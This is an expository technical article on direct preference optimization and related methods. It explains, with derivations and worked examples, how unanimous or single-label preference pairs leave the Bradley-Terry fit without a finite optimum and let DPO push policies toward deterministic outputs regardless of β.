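# Unanimous preference data and runaway confidence in pairwise preference training

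## What pairwise preference training fits

Pairwise preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model with comparisons. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as preferred (the winner) and the other as not preferred (the loser). Training on these pairs changes the model's policy, which is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs only one logistic loss. As in the closely related logistic regression, this loss has no finite best fit when the labels never conflict, so the model's confidence can keep growing for as long as training runs.

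Developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026), though comparisons put them slightly behind reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

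Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A is "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches your eye from all over the sky." Response B is "Because of Rayleigh scattering." Both are true, but 80% of people would prefer A, and the rest would prefer B because it is shorter. The true preference probability is then 80%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers A to B.

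### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody observes the 80% directly. A training set holds a few labels per pair, often just one, and a statistical model has to connect those labels to a probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 becomes 50%, a difference of 2 becomes 88%, and a difference of −2 becomes 12%. Its inverse is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so A's score has to exceed B's by about 1.39. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, because only the difference matters.

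In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. They also point out that it is logistic regression with each comparison entered as +1 for one item and −1 for the other. Its main restriction is that scores put all items in a single order, so with three or more items it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. With two responses, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one score difference. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which causes most of the trouble with unanimous labels.

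Training fits the scores by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the recorded labels. Suppose five judges compare the two responses and four choose A. If the model gives A a probability $p$ of winning, the likelihood of those five labels is $p^4(1-p)$, which is 0.031 at $p = 0.5$, 0.082 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.041 at $p = 0.95$. It peaks at $p = 0.8$, the share of judges who chose A. In practice, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which for a single preference pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$.

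Now suppose that only one judge looked, and chose A. The likelihood is then just $p$, which keeps rising as the score difference grows and reaches its ceiling of 1 at no finite difference. (Statisticians call the general version, with many comparisons and shared parameters, separation.)

For language models, the score is called a reward, $r(x,y)$. A neural network computes it from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, instead of fitting a separate score for each item in a fixed list. Comparisons on one prompt therefore also affect the predictions for other prompts, including ones with no labels.

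### From rewards to a policy

A reward only ranks responses. To get a model that writes better ones, the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in two stages: it fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy $\pi$ to earn high reward without moving far from a fixed starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the same language model after supervised fine-tuning, that is, after training on example answers. For each prompt the objective is to maximize

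$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy would lose diversity and collapse onto single high-reward answers.

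This objective has an exact solution. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward fits inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by that sum, $Z(x)$, produces one; call it $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is

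$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The new probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the sky question, with a reward difference of 1.39 and β = 1, the odds of A over B are four times the odds under the reference model.

### The DPO loss

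Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read this equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains involves only quantities that a language model can supply. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, and define the log-ratio gap

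$$h = \big[\log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)\big] - \big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the log odds of winner over loser under the policy, minus the same log odds under the reference model. The margin $m = \beta h$ replaces the score difference, so the policy's implied probability that the winner beats the loser is $\sigma(m)$. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over all preference pairs. DPO requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

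Both $h$ and $m$ are relative to the reference, so changing the reference resets them. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) runs DPO in sequential stages, each using the previous stage's model as its reference. It therefore measures margins against the original base model to keep them on one scale.

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimizer, which they note excludes cases where the loss pushes some rewards to infinity. Unanimous labels produce such cases, and β then no longer constrains DPO's optimum.

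### What a gradient step does

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each along the negative gradient. For one pair the step has the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the policy still gives to the wrong ranking, so pairs it ranks badly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

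Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference. Every $h$ is then zero, so every winner has an implied 50% chance of being preferred and every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two responses. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, falling to 0.2 at a margin of 1.39 and to 0.01 at about 4.6, but it never reaches zero.

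With conflicting labels this does no harm, because the labels push the margin in opposite directions and it settles where the pushes cancel. In the example with five judges, this happens when $\sigma(m)$ for A reaches 0.8. The four labels for A then each push with weight 0.2, and the one label for B pushes the other way with weight 0.8. Without the label for B, the margin keeps growing, though the push gets ever weaker.

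Lambert reports that preference training often lowers the probabilities of both the winner and the loser, the loser's by more. "Winner up, loser down" would be accurate if a model stored a separate adjustable number for each response, but a neural network shares its parameters across all responses, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two. The lost probability must move to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the preference data. Lambert says that the practical effect is not well known, but offers it as one possible reason why methods that generate fresh responses during training can do better. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses such a method, in which a reward model ranks two responses sampled from the current policy, and reports a significant improvement in alignment with human preferences over ordinary offline DPO.

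### Two kinds of unanimity

Labels for a pair are unanimous when every recorded label favors the same option, so a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues distinguish two situations that look identical in the data.

Sometimes all judges agree, and the true preference probability is 1. For example, no judge would choose response B if it were a string of random characters. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite score difference. This is correct in the sense that a very large margin describes the judges accurately, so any objection has to concern the margin's effect on the policy.

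Probably more often, the true probability that a judge prefers A is something like 0.8, and the dataset has too few labels to show it. With three judges, all three choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With five, all choose A about a third of the time. With one judge, the label is always unanimous, and one time in five it favors B. In these cases, a growing margin misrepresents what people prefer, and more labels would reveal the error.

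Figures from the original DPO paper suggest how much disagreement single labels can hide. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of forum posts. Two judges agreed only 65% of the time when the summaries came from two competitive methods, and 87% of the time when one method was clearly poor. If opinion were split the same way on every pair, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 77 to 23. Yet the paper also trains on a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues in which each pair of responses has one preference label.

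Filtering can also make preference data unanimous. For Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B*, a model that writes cited research reports, two AI judges compared each pair of reports, and the developers kept only the pairs on which both agreed. They put the judges' agreement with human preferences at 95%, so the labels are probably good. But this kind of filter removes the disagreements that would show which comparisons were close. If two independent judges each preferred A with probability 0.8, A would win 94% of the comparisons that passed the filter.

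Other datasets use no vote. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) pairs a reasoning trace from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's trace as the winner. The gap in quality is deliberate, and people would plausibly be unanimous on many of these pairs. But the label depends only on which model wrote the trace, so it stays the same even when the smaller model does better.

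### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to the preference probability $\sigma(m)$, which is the probability the policy implicitly assigns to a judge choosing the winner. The standard for this probability is preference calibration, which means that among pairs where the model gives the winner 80%, about 80% of judges should agree, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that gives A 99% in the sky example is overconfident, even though it ranks the more popular response first.

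Confidence can also refer to the concentration of the policy, which is how much of its probability sits on a few responses. The opposite is diversity, which is how widely the policy spreads its probability over acceptable responses. A policy that always answers with A has lost diversity, because B is true and a fifth of readers prefer it.

The preference probability $\sigma(m)$ can be very different from the probability that the policy produces A rather than B. At the start of DPO, the policy might produce A ninety-nine times for every B, and $\sigma(m)$ would still be 50%, because the margin measures only change from the reference. Even a perfectly calibrated preference probability doesn't determine the policy. The table below assumes that the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, and that training reaches exactly $\sigma(m) = 0.8$. The values of β are the four that Rafailov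 and colleagues tried in their sentiment experiment.

| β | Log-ratio gap $h$ | Change in the odds of A over B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | × 1.3 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.39 | × 4 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | × 1 million | over 99.999% |
| 0.05 | 27.7 | × 1 trillion | nearly 100% |

So a small β makes the policy nearly deterministic between these two responses even when the labels conflict and the fit is exact. This is the intended solution of the KL-regularized objective, unlike runaway confidence, in which $m$ itself has no finite limit. The factors look less extreme for long responses, since a shift of 14 in log odds over 200 words averages 0.07 per word.

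The runaway confidence that follows from unanimous labels concerns the preference probability and the concentration of the policy. People often call a model confident when they mean its calibration about facts, which is a separate property. A model is calibrated if the statements it makes with 90% certainty are true 90% of the time. The DPO loss has no term for truth. Responses A and B are equally correct, and the size of the margin between them doesn't measure how sure the model is that air scatters blue light.

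## Why consistent comparisons can leave no finite best fit

For one pair with one label, the score difference has no finite best value. A training set contains thousands of pairs, and one set of parameters has to fit them all, so a win in one pair can limit a score in another. Whether it does depends on the pattern of wins, and statisticians worked out the exact condition decades ago, in one form for logistic regression and in another for the Bradley-Terry model.

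### Separation in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from numerical features, such as a person's age and income. Let $x_i$ be the features of observation $i$, and let $y_i$ be +1 if the outcome was yes and −1 if it was no. The model has a vector $b$ with one coefficient per feature, and it assigns the recorded outcome the probability $\sigma(y_i\,x_i^\top b)$. The number in parentheses is positive if this probability is above 1/2, negative if it is below 1/2, and zero if it equals 1/2.

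Complete separation means that some choice of $b$ makes this number positive for every observation. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) gives a small example in which an age of 25 divides the two outcomes perfectly. If two people aged exactly 25 with opposite outcomes are added, no rule based on age can get both right, but the old rule gives each of them a value of zero, not a negative one. This is quasi-complete separation, in which some choice of $b$ makes the number positive for some observations and negative for none, but no choice makes it positive for all. In the remaining case, overlap, every $b$ other than zero gets at least one observation wrong.

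According to *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021), Silvapulle proved in 1981 that, for a range of models of this kind, finite estimates exist exactly when the data overlap to a certain degree. In 1984, Albert and Anderson introduced the classification of data into complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap, and showed that under either kind of separation at least one coefficient has an infinite estimate.

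The proof that separation rules out a finite estimate is short. Let $\alpha$ be a separating choice of coefficients and write $z_i = y_i\,x_i^\top\alpha$, so that every $z_i$ is at least zero and some are positive. Start from any coefficients $b$ whatever and move a distance $c$ in the direction $\alpha$. The log-likelihood $\ell$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\ell(b + c\,\alpha) = \sum_i z_i\;\sigma\!\big(-y_i\,x_i^\top b - c\,z_i\big) > 0.$$

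No term in the sum is negative, and at least one is positive because σ never reaches zero. Moving any finite $b$ further in the separating direction therefore increases the likelihood, so no finite $b$ maximizes it. The likelihood approaches 1 under complete separation but a limit below 1 under quasi-complete separation, because the scaling doesn't change the probabilities of the tied observations.

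When the data overlap, moving the coefficients far enough in any direction makes some recorded outcome almost impossible, so the likelihood eventually falls. The maximum therefore lies at a finite point. Albert and Anderson also proved that this maximum is unique, as *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) recounts.

Separation can occur in ordinary data. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) finds quasi-complete separation in a standard dataset on visits to Lake Somerville, in which everyone who paid the annual user fee also visited the lake that year. The coefficient for the fee therefore has no finite estimate. An analyst who doesn't run a software test for separation may trust whatever number the fitting program prints.

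### Ford's condition

In the Bradley-Terry model, the number in brackets is the winner's score minus the loser's. A separating choice is therefore a set of scores in which every winner scores at least as high as the item it beat, and at least one scores higher.

In 1957, Lester Ford found the condition under which a finite best fit exists. Fang and colleagues state his theorem in terms of a win graph, which has a point for every item and an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. A finite best fit exists, and is unique once the scores have a fixed sum, if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. Equivalently, however one splits the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

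If even one item wins or loses all its comparisons, the strong connection condition fails and the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best fit. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions lost every game.

The reason becomes visible in the score equations, which set the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. If items $i$ and $j$ met $n_{ij}$ times, the equation for item $i$ is

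$$\text{wins of } i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins under the model. At the best fit, every item's expected wins equal its actual wins. The Lions had zero wins, but any finite score gives them some chance of winning each game, so their expected wins exceed zero.

The same argument works for groups. If a group has beaten outsiders but never lost to one, we can add up the equations for its members. Each comparison inside the group adds 1 to both sides, so these cancel. That leaves the number of wins over outsiders on the left and the sum of the probabilities of those wins on the right. With finite scores, each probability is below 1, so the two sides can't be equal.

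Conversely, suppose that Ford's condition holds and the scores move apart without limit. If the items are ordered by score, at least one gap between neighbors must also grow without limit, because the number of items is fixed. By Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten an item above it. The probability of that win shrinks to zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole dataset. The best fit must therefore have finite scores. It is unique because the logarithm of σ curves downward everywhere, so a point between two different best fits would fit even better.

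### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and judges preferred a over b, b over c, and a over c. These labels are all consistent with the order a, b, c. Response a won both of its comparisons, so its score equation is $\sigma(r_a - r_b) + \sigma(r_a - r_c) = 2$, which no finite scores satisfy.

Now add one reversed label, c over a. The win graph contains the loop a → b → c → a, and Ford's condition holds. The equations become

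$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(r_a - r_b) + 2\,\sigma(r_a - r_c) &= 2,\\
\sigma(r_b - r_a) + \sigma(r_b - r_c) &= 1,\\
\sigma(r_c - r_b) + 2\,\sigma(r_c - r_a) &= 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle equation puts b halfway between a and c. Setting $r_b = 0$, $r_a = s$ and $r_c = -s$ leaves $\sigma(s) + 2\sigma(2s) = 2$. With $t = e^s$ this simplifies to $t^3 = t + 2$, so $t$ is about 1.52 and $s$ is about 0.42. The scores of a, b and c are therefore about 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

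The table shows the likelihood of the labels as the three scores spread apart.

| Scores of a, b, c | Three consistent labels | With c over a added |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.42, 0, −0.42 | 0.254 | 0.077 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.471 | 0.056 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.762 | 0.014 |
| 5, 0, −5 | 0.987 | 0.00004 |

The extra label compares only a and c, but it limits every score. The model now assigns a 60% probability to a beating b, and the same to b beating c, even though the only label for each pair records that result. It assigns a 70% probability to a beating c, although each won once, because a's win over b and b's win over c also count in a's favor.

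Of the three possible reversals, only c over a creates a loop through all three items. If the reversed label had been b over a, then a and b would have come out level, but c would still have had no wins, so both would have moved infinitely far ahead of it.

Unanimous labels do not always lead to separation. If three labels form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, the unique best fit gives all three responses the same score and every comparison a probability of 50%. There is no finite best fit when all the labels agree with some common ranking. Unanimous labels can form such a cycle only if responses appear in more than one comparison.

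### What the data still determine

When Ford's condition fails, some fitted probabilities may still be informative. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to classify them by following chains of wins. If a chain runs from i to j and another runs back from j to i, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only from i to j, the probability is 1. If no chain runs either way, any value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

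In their example, teams a and b play twice and win once each. Teams c and d do the same. Then a beats c in the only game between the two groups. Every team has at least one win and one loss, so no team looks unbeatable, but no chain of wins leads from c or d back to a or b. This is quasi-complete separation, and it makes the fitted probability that b beats d 100%, although the two have never met and the only evidence is one game between other teams. Within each group the estimate is 50%, so the likelihood of all five results can't exceed one sixteenth.

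Butler and Whelan then refit the same five results with an added parameter for home advantage. The home team won all four games within the groups, and a's strength can explain its away win at c. The model can now account for all five results, and the likelihood approaches 1. The added parameter has turned quasi-complete separation into complete separation. In text comparisons, the equivalent of home advantage is an effect of which response the judge reads first.

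### Preference data with one label per pair

Preference datasets for language models fail Ford's condition because they contain too few comparisons. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that each comparison typically appears only once in large-scale preference training. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that only a limited number of responses are compared, and those only sparsely.

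Since preferences compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own win graph. In a typical dataset, this graph has two points joined by one arrow, with no other comparison to provide a path back. If every response had its own freely adjustable score, a dataset of 170,000 such pairs would contain 170,000 separate cases of complete separation. Collecting more prompts in the same format would only add more cases.

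Finite fits usually exist when items are compared with many opponents. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, consider designs in which every pair of $n$ items has at least some minimum chance of being compared. They prove that a unique finite fit exists with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows, if the true scores stay within a fixed range and the guaranteed average number of opponents per item grows faster than the square of $\log n$. A leaderboard that ranks a few hundred language models by many thousands of votes can plausibly come close to meeting these conditions, but responses that each have exactly one opponent can't.

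### Why more parameters make separation easier

Labels can conflict even when each pair has only one, because a reward model computes its scores from features that many responses share. Suppose a reward model uses only length, the two responses in each of ten pairs differ in length by the same amount, and the longer one wins six times. The four wins for shorter responses conflict with the other six, so the best fit is finite. It gives the longer response a 60% probability of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41.

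Adding features makes it easier to fit comparisons that would otherwise conflict. If the reward is $w^\top\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a response's feature vector and $w$ holds the coefficients, then each comparison contributes one difference vector $d_i = \varphi(\text{winner}) - \varphi(\text{loser})$. The data are completely separated if some $w$ makes every $w^\top d_i$ positive. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons, then some $w$ satisfies $w^\top d_i = 1$ for every comparison. This is true for any labels, including ones chosen by coin flips.

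*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes an older result by Thomas Cover for random features and coin-flip labels. In large datasets, the observations almost certainly overlap if there are fewer than half as many features as observations, and are almost certainly separated if there are more. With 10,000 comparisons, the switch comes at about 5,000 features.

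Candès and Sur extend this to labels that depend on the features, assuming the features are normally distributed. The stronger the dependence, the fewer features it takes to separate the data, so more predictable labels make a finite fit less likely. The threshold approaches zero as the labels become fully predictable. It also falls when the labels are lopsided. For labels that take the same value 90% of the time, the theory predicts a threshold of 0.255 features per observation. In simulations with 4,000 observations, a finite estimate existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

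These thresholds don't carry over directly to a language model, whose features are neither random nor fixed. But a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 170,000 preference pairs has an extreme ratio of about 41,000 parameters per pair. And once a reward model ranks every training comparison correctly, the data are separable, with no need for a theory of random features. Reward models usually end in a linear layer, so multiplying that layer's weights by a constant greater than 1 multiplies every score difference by the same constant and raises the likelihood.

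Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that single labels could in principle push score differences to infinity, but they expect the smoothness of neural networks to keep the differences finite and meaningful. In their synthetic experiments, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted differences that correlated with the true ones, which supports the claim that they are meaningful. But that correlation stays the same if all scores double, so it can't show whether the scores have stopped growing. Smoothness can shape the relative sizes of the differences, but a finite optimum also requires something that limits their overall scale.

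### An infinite estimate and an undetermined one

Separation is easy to confuse with an undetermined estimate, where some change to the scores leaves the likelihood exactly the same, so several sets of scores fit equally well. Adding a constant to all scores is a harmless example. Under separation, some change to the scores always improves the likelihood.

In Butler and Whelan's example, the game between a and c is the only link between the two groups of teams. Without it, the probability that a beats c is undetermined. Adding it makes the fitted probability 1 and the score difference infinite. Both problems can also occur together. If a beats b and a beats c, then a is infinitely far ahead of both, while the comparison between b and c remains undetermined.

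Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, prove that if some possible response to a prompt never appears in the data, DPO always faces the second problem, in which any best fit that exists has equally good alternatives. Every prompt meets this condition because the number of possible responses is unlimited.

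Suppose that four of five judges prefer A in the sky question, that β is 1, and that the reference model gives A 10%, B 10% and all other responses 80%. The labels conflict, so the loss is lowest at a finite margin of 1.39, where the policy produces A four times as often as B. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it is equally low for policies that give A, B and all other responses 16%, 4% and 80%; 76%, 19% and 5%; or 0.8%, 0.2% and 99%. Only one policy can be the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, and the DPO loss alone doesn't determine which. The probabilities of winner and loser can also fall together without changing the loss, and Lambert reports that they often do fall together.

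In practice, shared parameters do influence responses outside the data, but apparently not enough. Hong and colleagues trained a model with DPO and then examined responses taken from different prompts. Hardly any judge would prefer such a response, so its implied reward should be far below that of an ordinary rejected response, but they found that it was not substantially lower.

A conflicting label can make an infinite score difference finite. Even if 1,000 labels favor one response and only one favors the other, the fitted difference is only about 6.9. A penalty such as Firth's can also make the difference finite, without any new labels. But neither method, applied only to the observed pairs, determines the probability of a response that appears in none of them, so that problem needs a different treatment.

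Hong and colleagues address that gap with a loss that compares each winner with its loser and with responses to other prompts. They prove that their underlying model has a unique best fit given the full distribution of human preferences, and they report better benchmark results than DPO's. With a finite dataset, though, the added responses always lose their comparisons. If no winner also appears as a loser for the same prompt, raising a winner's score relative to all the others still lowers the loss, so the added comparisons don't stop the scores from growing.

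## Why DPO's optimum ignores the reference model when labels never conflict

When labels are unanimous, the reference model doesn't limit how far DPO training can move the policy. DPO derives from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference, but the DPO loss contains no such penalty. The reference enters the loss only as a fixed number inside the logistic function, so it doesn't keep the margin from growing without limit.

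### The reference model as an offset

For one preference pair, let $u$ be the policy's log odds of winner over loser, and let $u_{\text{ref}}$ be the same log odds under the reference model. The log-ratio gap is $h = u - u_{\text{ref}}$, and the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta u - \beta u_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is a logistic regression loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats DPO as predicting a binary label from a prompt and two responses. Training can change $u$ but not $\beta u_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed term that statisticians call an offset. For example, a medical researcher who already knows each patient's baseline risk can enter it as an offset, so that the regression estimates only how a treatment changes that risk.

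A prior or a penalty works differently because it adds a separate term to the loss that grows as the policy moves away from the reference. For one pair with one label and β = 1, adding $0.05h^2$ to the loss puts the minimum at a gap $h$ of about 1.6, and the best policy then moves with the reference. Without the added term, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows.

The offset does matter when labels conflict. If a share $p$ of the labels favors response A, the loss for that pair is lowest at

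$$u = u_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose that 80% of judges prefer A in the sky question, and that the reference model already produces A four times as often as B. With β = 1, DPO's optimum multiplies those odds by four again, so the policy produces A sixteen times as often as B. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They point out that $h$ is zero at the reference whatever the preferences are, and that for virtually any preference data the loss falls when $h$ moves away from zero. DPO therefore pulls the policy away even from a reference model that was already right. The optimum in this example still depends on the reference and on β. As $p$ approaches 1, however, the second term in the formula goes to infinity, so the sum does too, whatever the value of $u_{\text{ref}}$.

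The same holds for many pairs with shared parameters. The earlier proof that separation rules out a finite estimate relied on a sum of terms that are never negative and not all zero. With an offset $o_i$ for each observation, that sum becomes

$$\sum_i z_i\;\sigma\!\big(-y_i\,x_i^\top b - o_i - c\,z_i\big) > 0.$$

The offsets make individual terms larger or smaller, but σ still never reaches zero, so the likelihood still rises forever in the separating direction.

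For log-linear policies, the reference drops out of the loss after a change of variables. In such a policy, the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ holds the response's features and $\theta$ their weights. If the reference is a policy of the same kind with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the margin is $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top(\varphi_w - \varphi_l)$. Substituting $b = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ turns the loss into that of ordinary logistic regression in $b$. The reference only determines which policy corresponds to $b = 0$, where training usually starts.

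### Why the loser's probability goes to zero

Solving the definition of the margin for the loser's probability gives

$$\pi(y_l|x) = \pi(y_w|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\,e^{-m/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\,e^{-m/\beta}.$$

The inequality holds because the winner's probability can't exceed 1. With unanimous labels, the loss approaches its lower limit only as $m$ goes to infinity, and then $e^{-m/\beta}$ goes to zero for every finite β. Even if the reference model strongly prefers the loser, producing B a thousand times as often as A, the policy's log odds start 6.9 lower but still go to infinity.

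β does change how much the loss can still fall once the policy is nearly deterministic. In the table below, the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, and the policy produces A 99 times as often as B. The loss started at 0.69.

| β | Margin $m$ | Implied preference probability | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | nearly 100% | 0.0000000001 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 61% | 0.49 |
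| 0.05 | 0.23 | 56% | 0.58 |

With β = 0.1, the policy has almost stopped producing B while most of the loss remains, so training will push it much further. With β = 5, so little loss remains that a real run would probably have stopped long before. In practice a large β can therefore keep a policy near the reference for a long time, but the optimum is the same in all four rows. (β also multiplies the gradient and so scales the size of each update, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains.)

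### The argument from unbounded log odds

Azar and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the KL-regularized objective. They show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF both maximize the average log odds that the policy's responses win, minus β times the KL divergence. Log odds have no upper bound. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. At 100% the log odds are infinite, and no finite multiple of the KL divergence can outweigh them. The regularization therefore has less effect as preferences become more deterministic.

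Azar and colleagues add that the infinite reward can be an error caused by having too few labels, which can make a true preference probability of 0.8 look like 1.0. The policy that best fits those labels still never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

The error is larger when β is high, which is when the developer wants the policy to stay close to the reference. If the reference is equally likely to produce A or B, the optimum for the true preference gives B 20% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 43% at β = 5, while the optimum for the observed labels gives B zero probability in both cases. If a pair's only label favors B, the optimum never produces A, even though most people prefer it.

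Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log odds with the preference probability, which can't exceed 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimization (IPO), trains each pair's log-ratio gap toward a finite target that depends on β.

### Experiments with three and four responses

To test the diagnosis, Azar and colleagues trained very small policies with one adjustable number (a logit) per response and a softmax, which turns the numbers into probabilities. The first dataset contains three responses and three labels: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine comparisons per step, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

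DPO converged to a policy that always produces response a for every β tested. IPO's policy did not become deterministic when regularization was strong. Results hardly varied between seeds. The theory of separation predicts DPO's result, since the three labels agree with a common ranking and response a never loses. The experiment confirms what minimizing the loss produces when an optimizer has thousands of steps to fit three numbers, but it doesn't show how close a language model gets to that outcome in a normal run.

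Three single labels, one for each pair of responses, can form either a consistent ranking or a cycle. Azar and colleagues mention the cycle but concentrate on the ranking. With a cycle, by contrast, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores, so every log-ratio gap is zero and DPO's optimum is exactly the reference policy.

Azar and colleagues also report a result that does not follow from the loss. Their dataset, as printed, has two labels, a over b and b over a, and response c appears in no comparison. They report that DPO drives the probability of c to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowers it gradually as the regularization weakens. But the log odds of a over b equal the difference between the logits of a and b, so the logit of c doesn't appear in the DPO loss and its gradient is always zero. The two opposite labels balance when the ratio of a to b is the same as under the reference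 model. If training starts from the reference model, c should therefore keep its reference probability, apart from small fluctuations caused by randomly sampling the comparisons. The same is true of IPO, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b.

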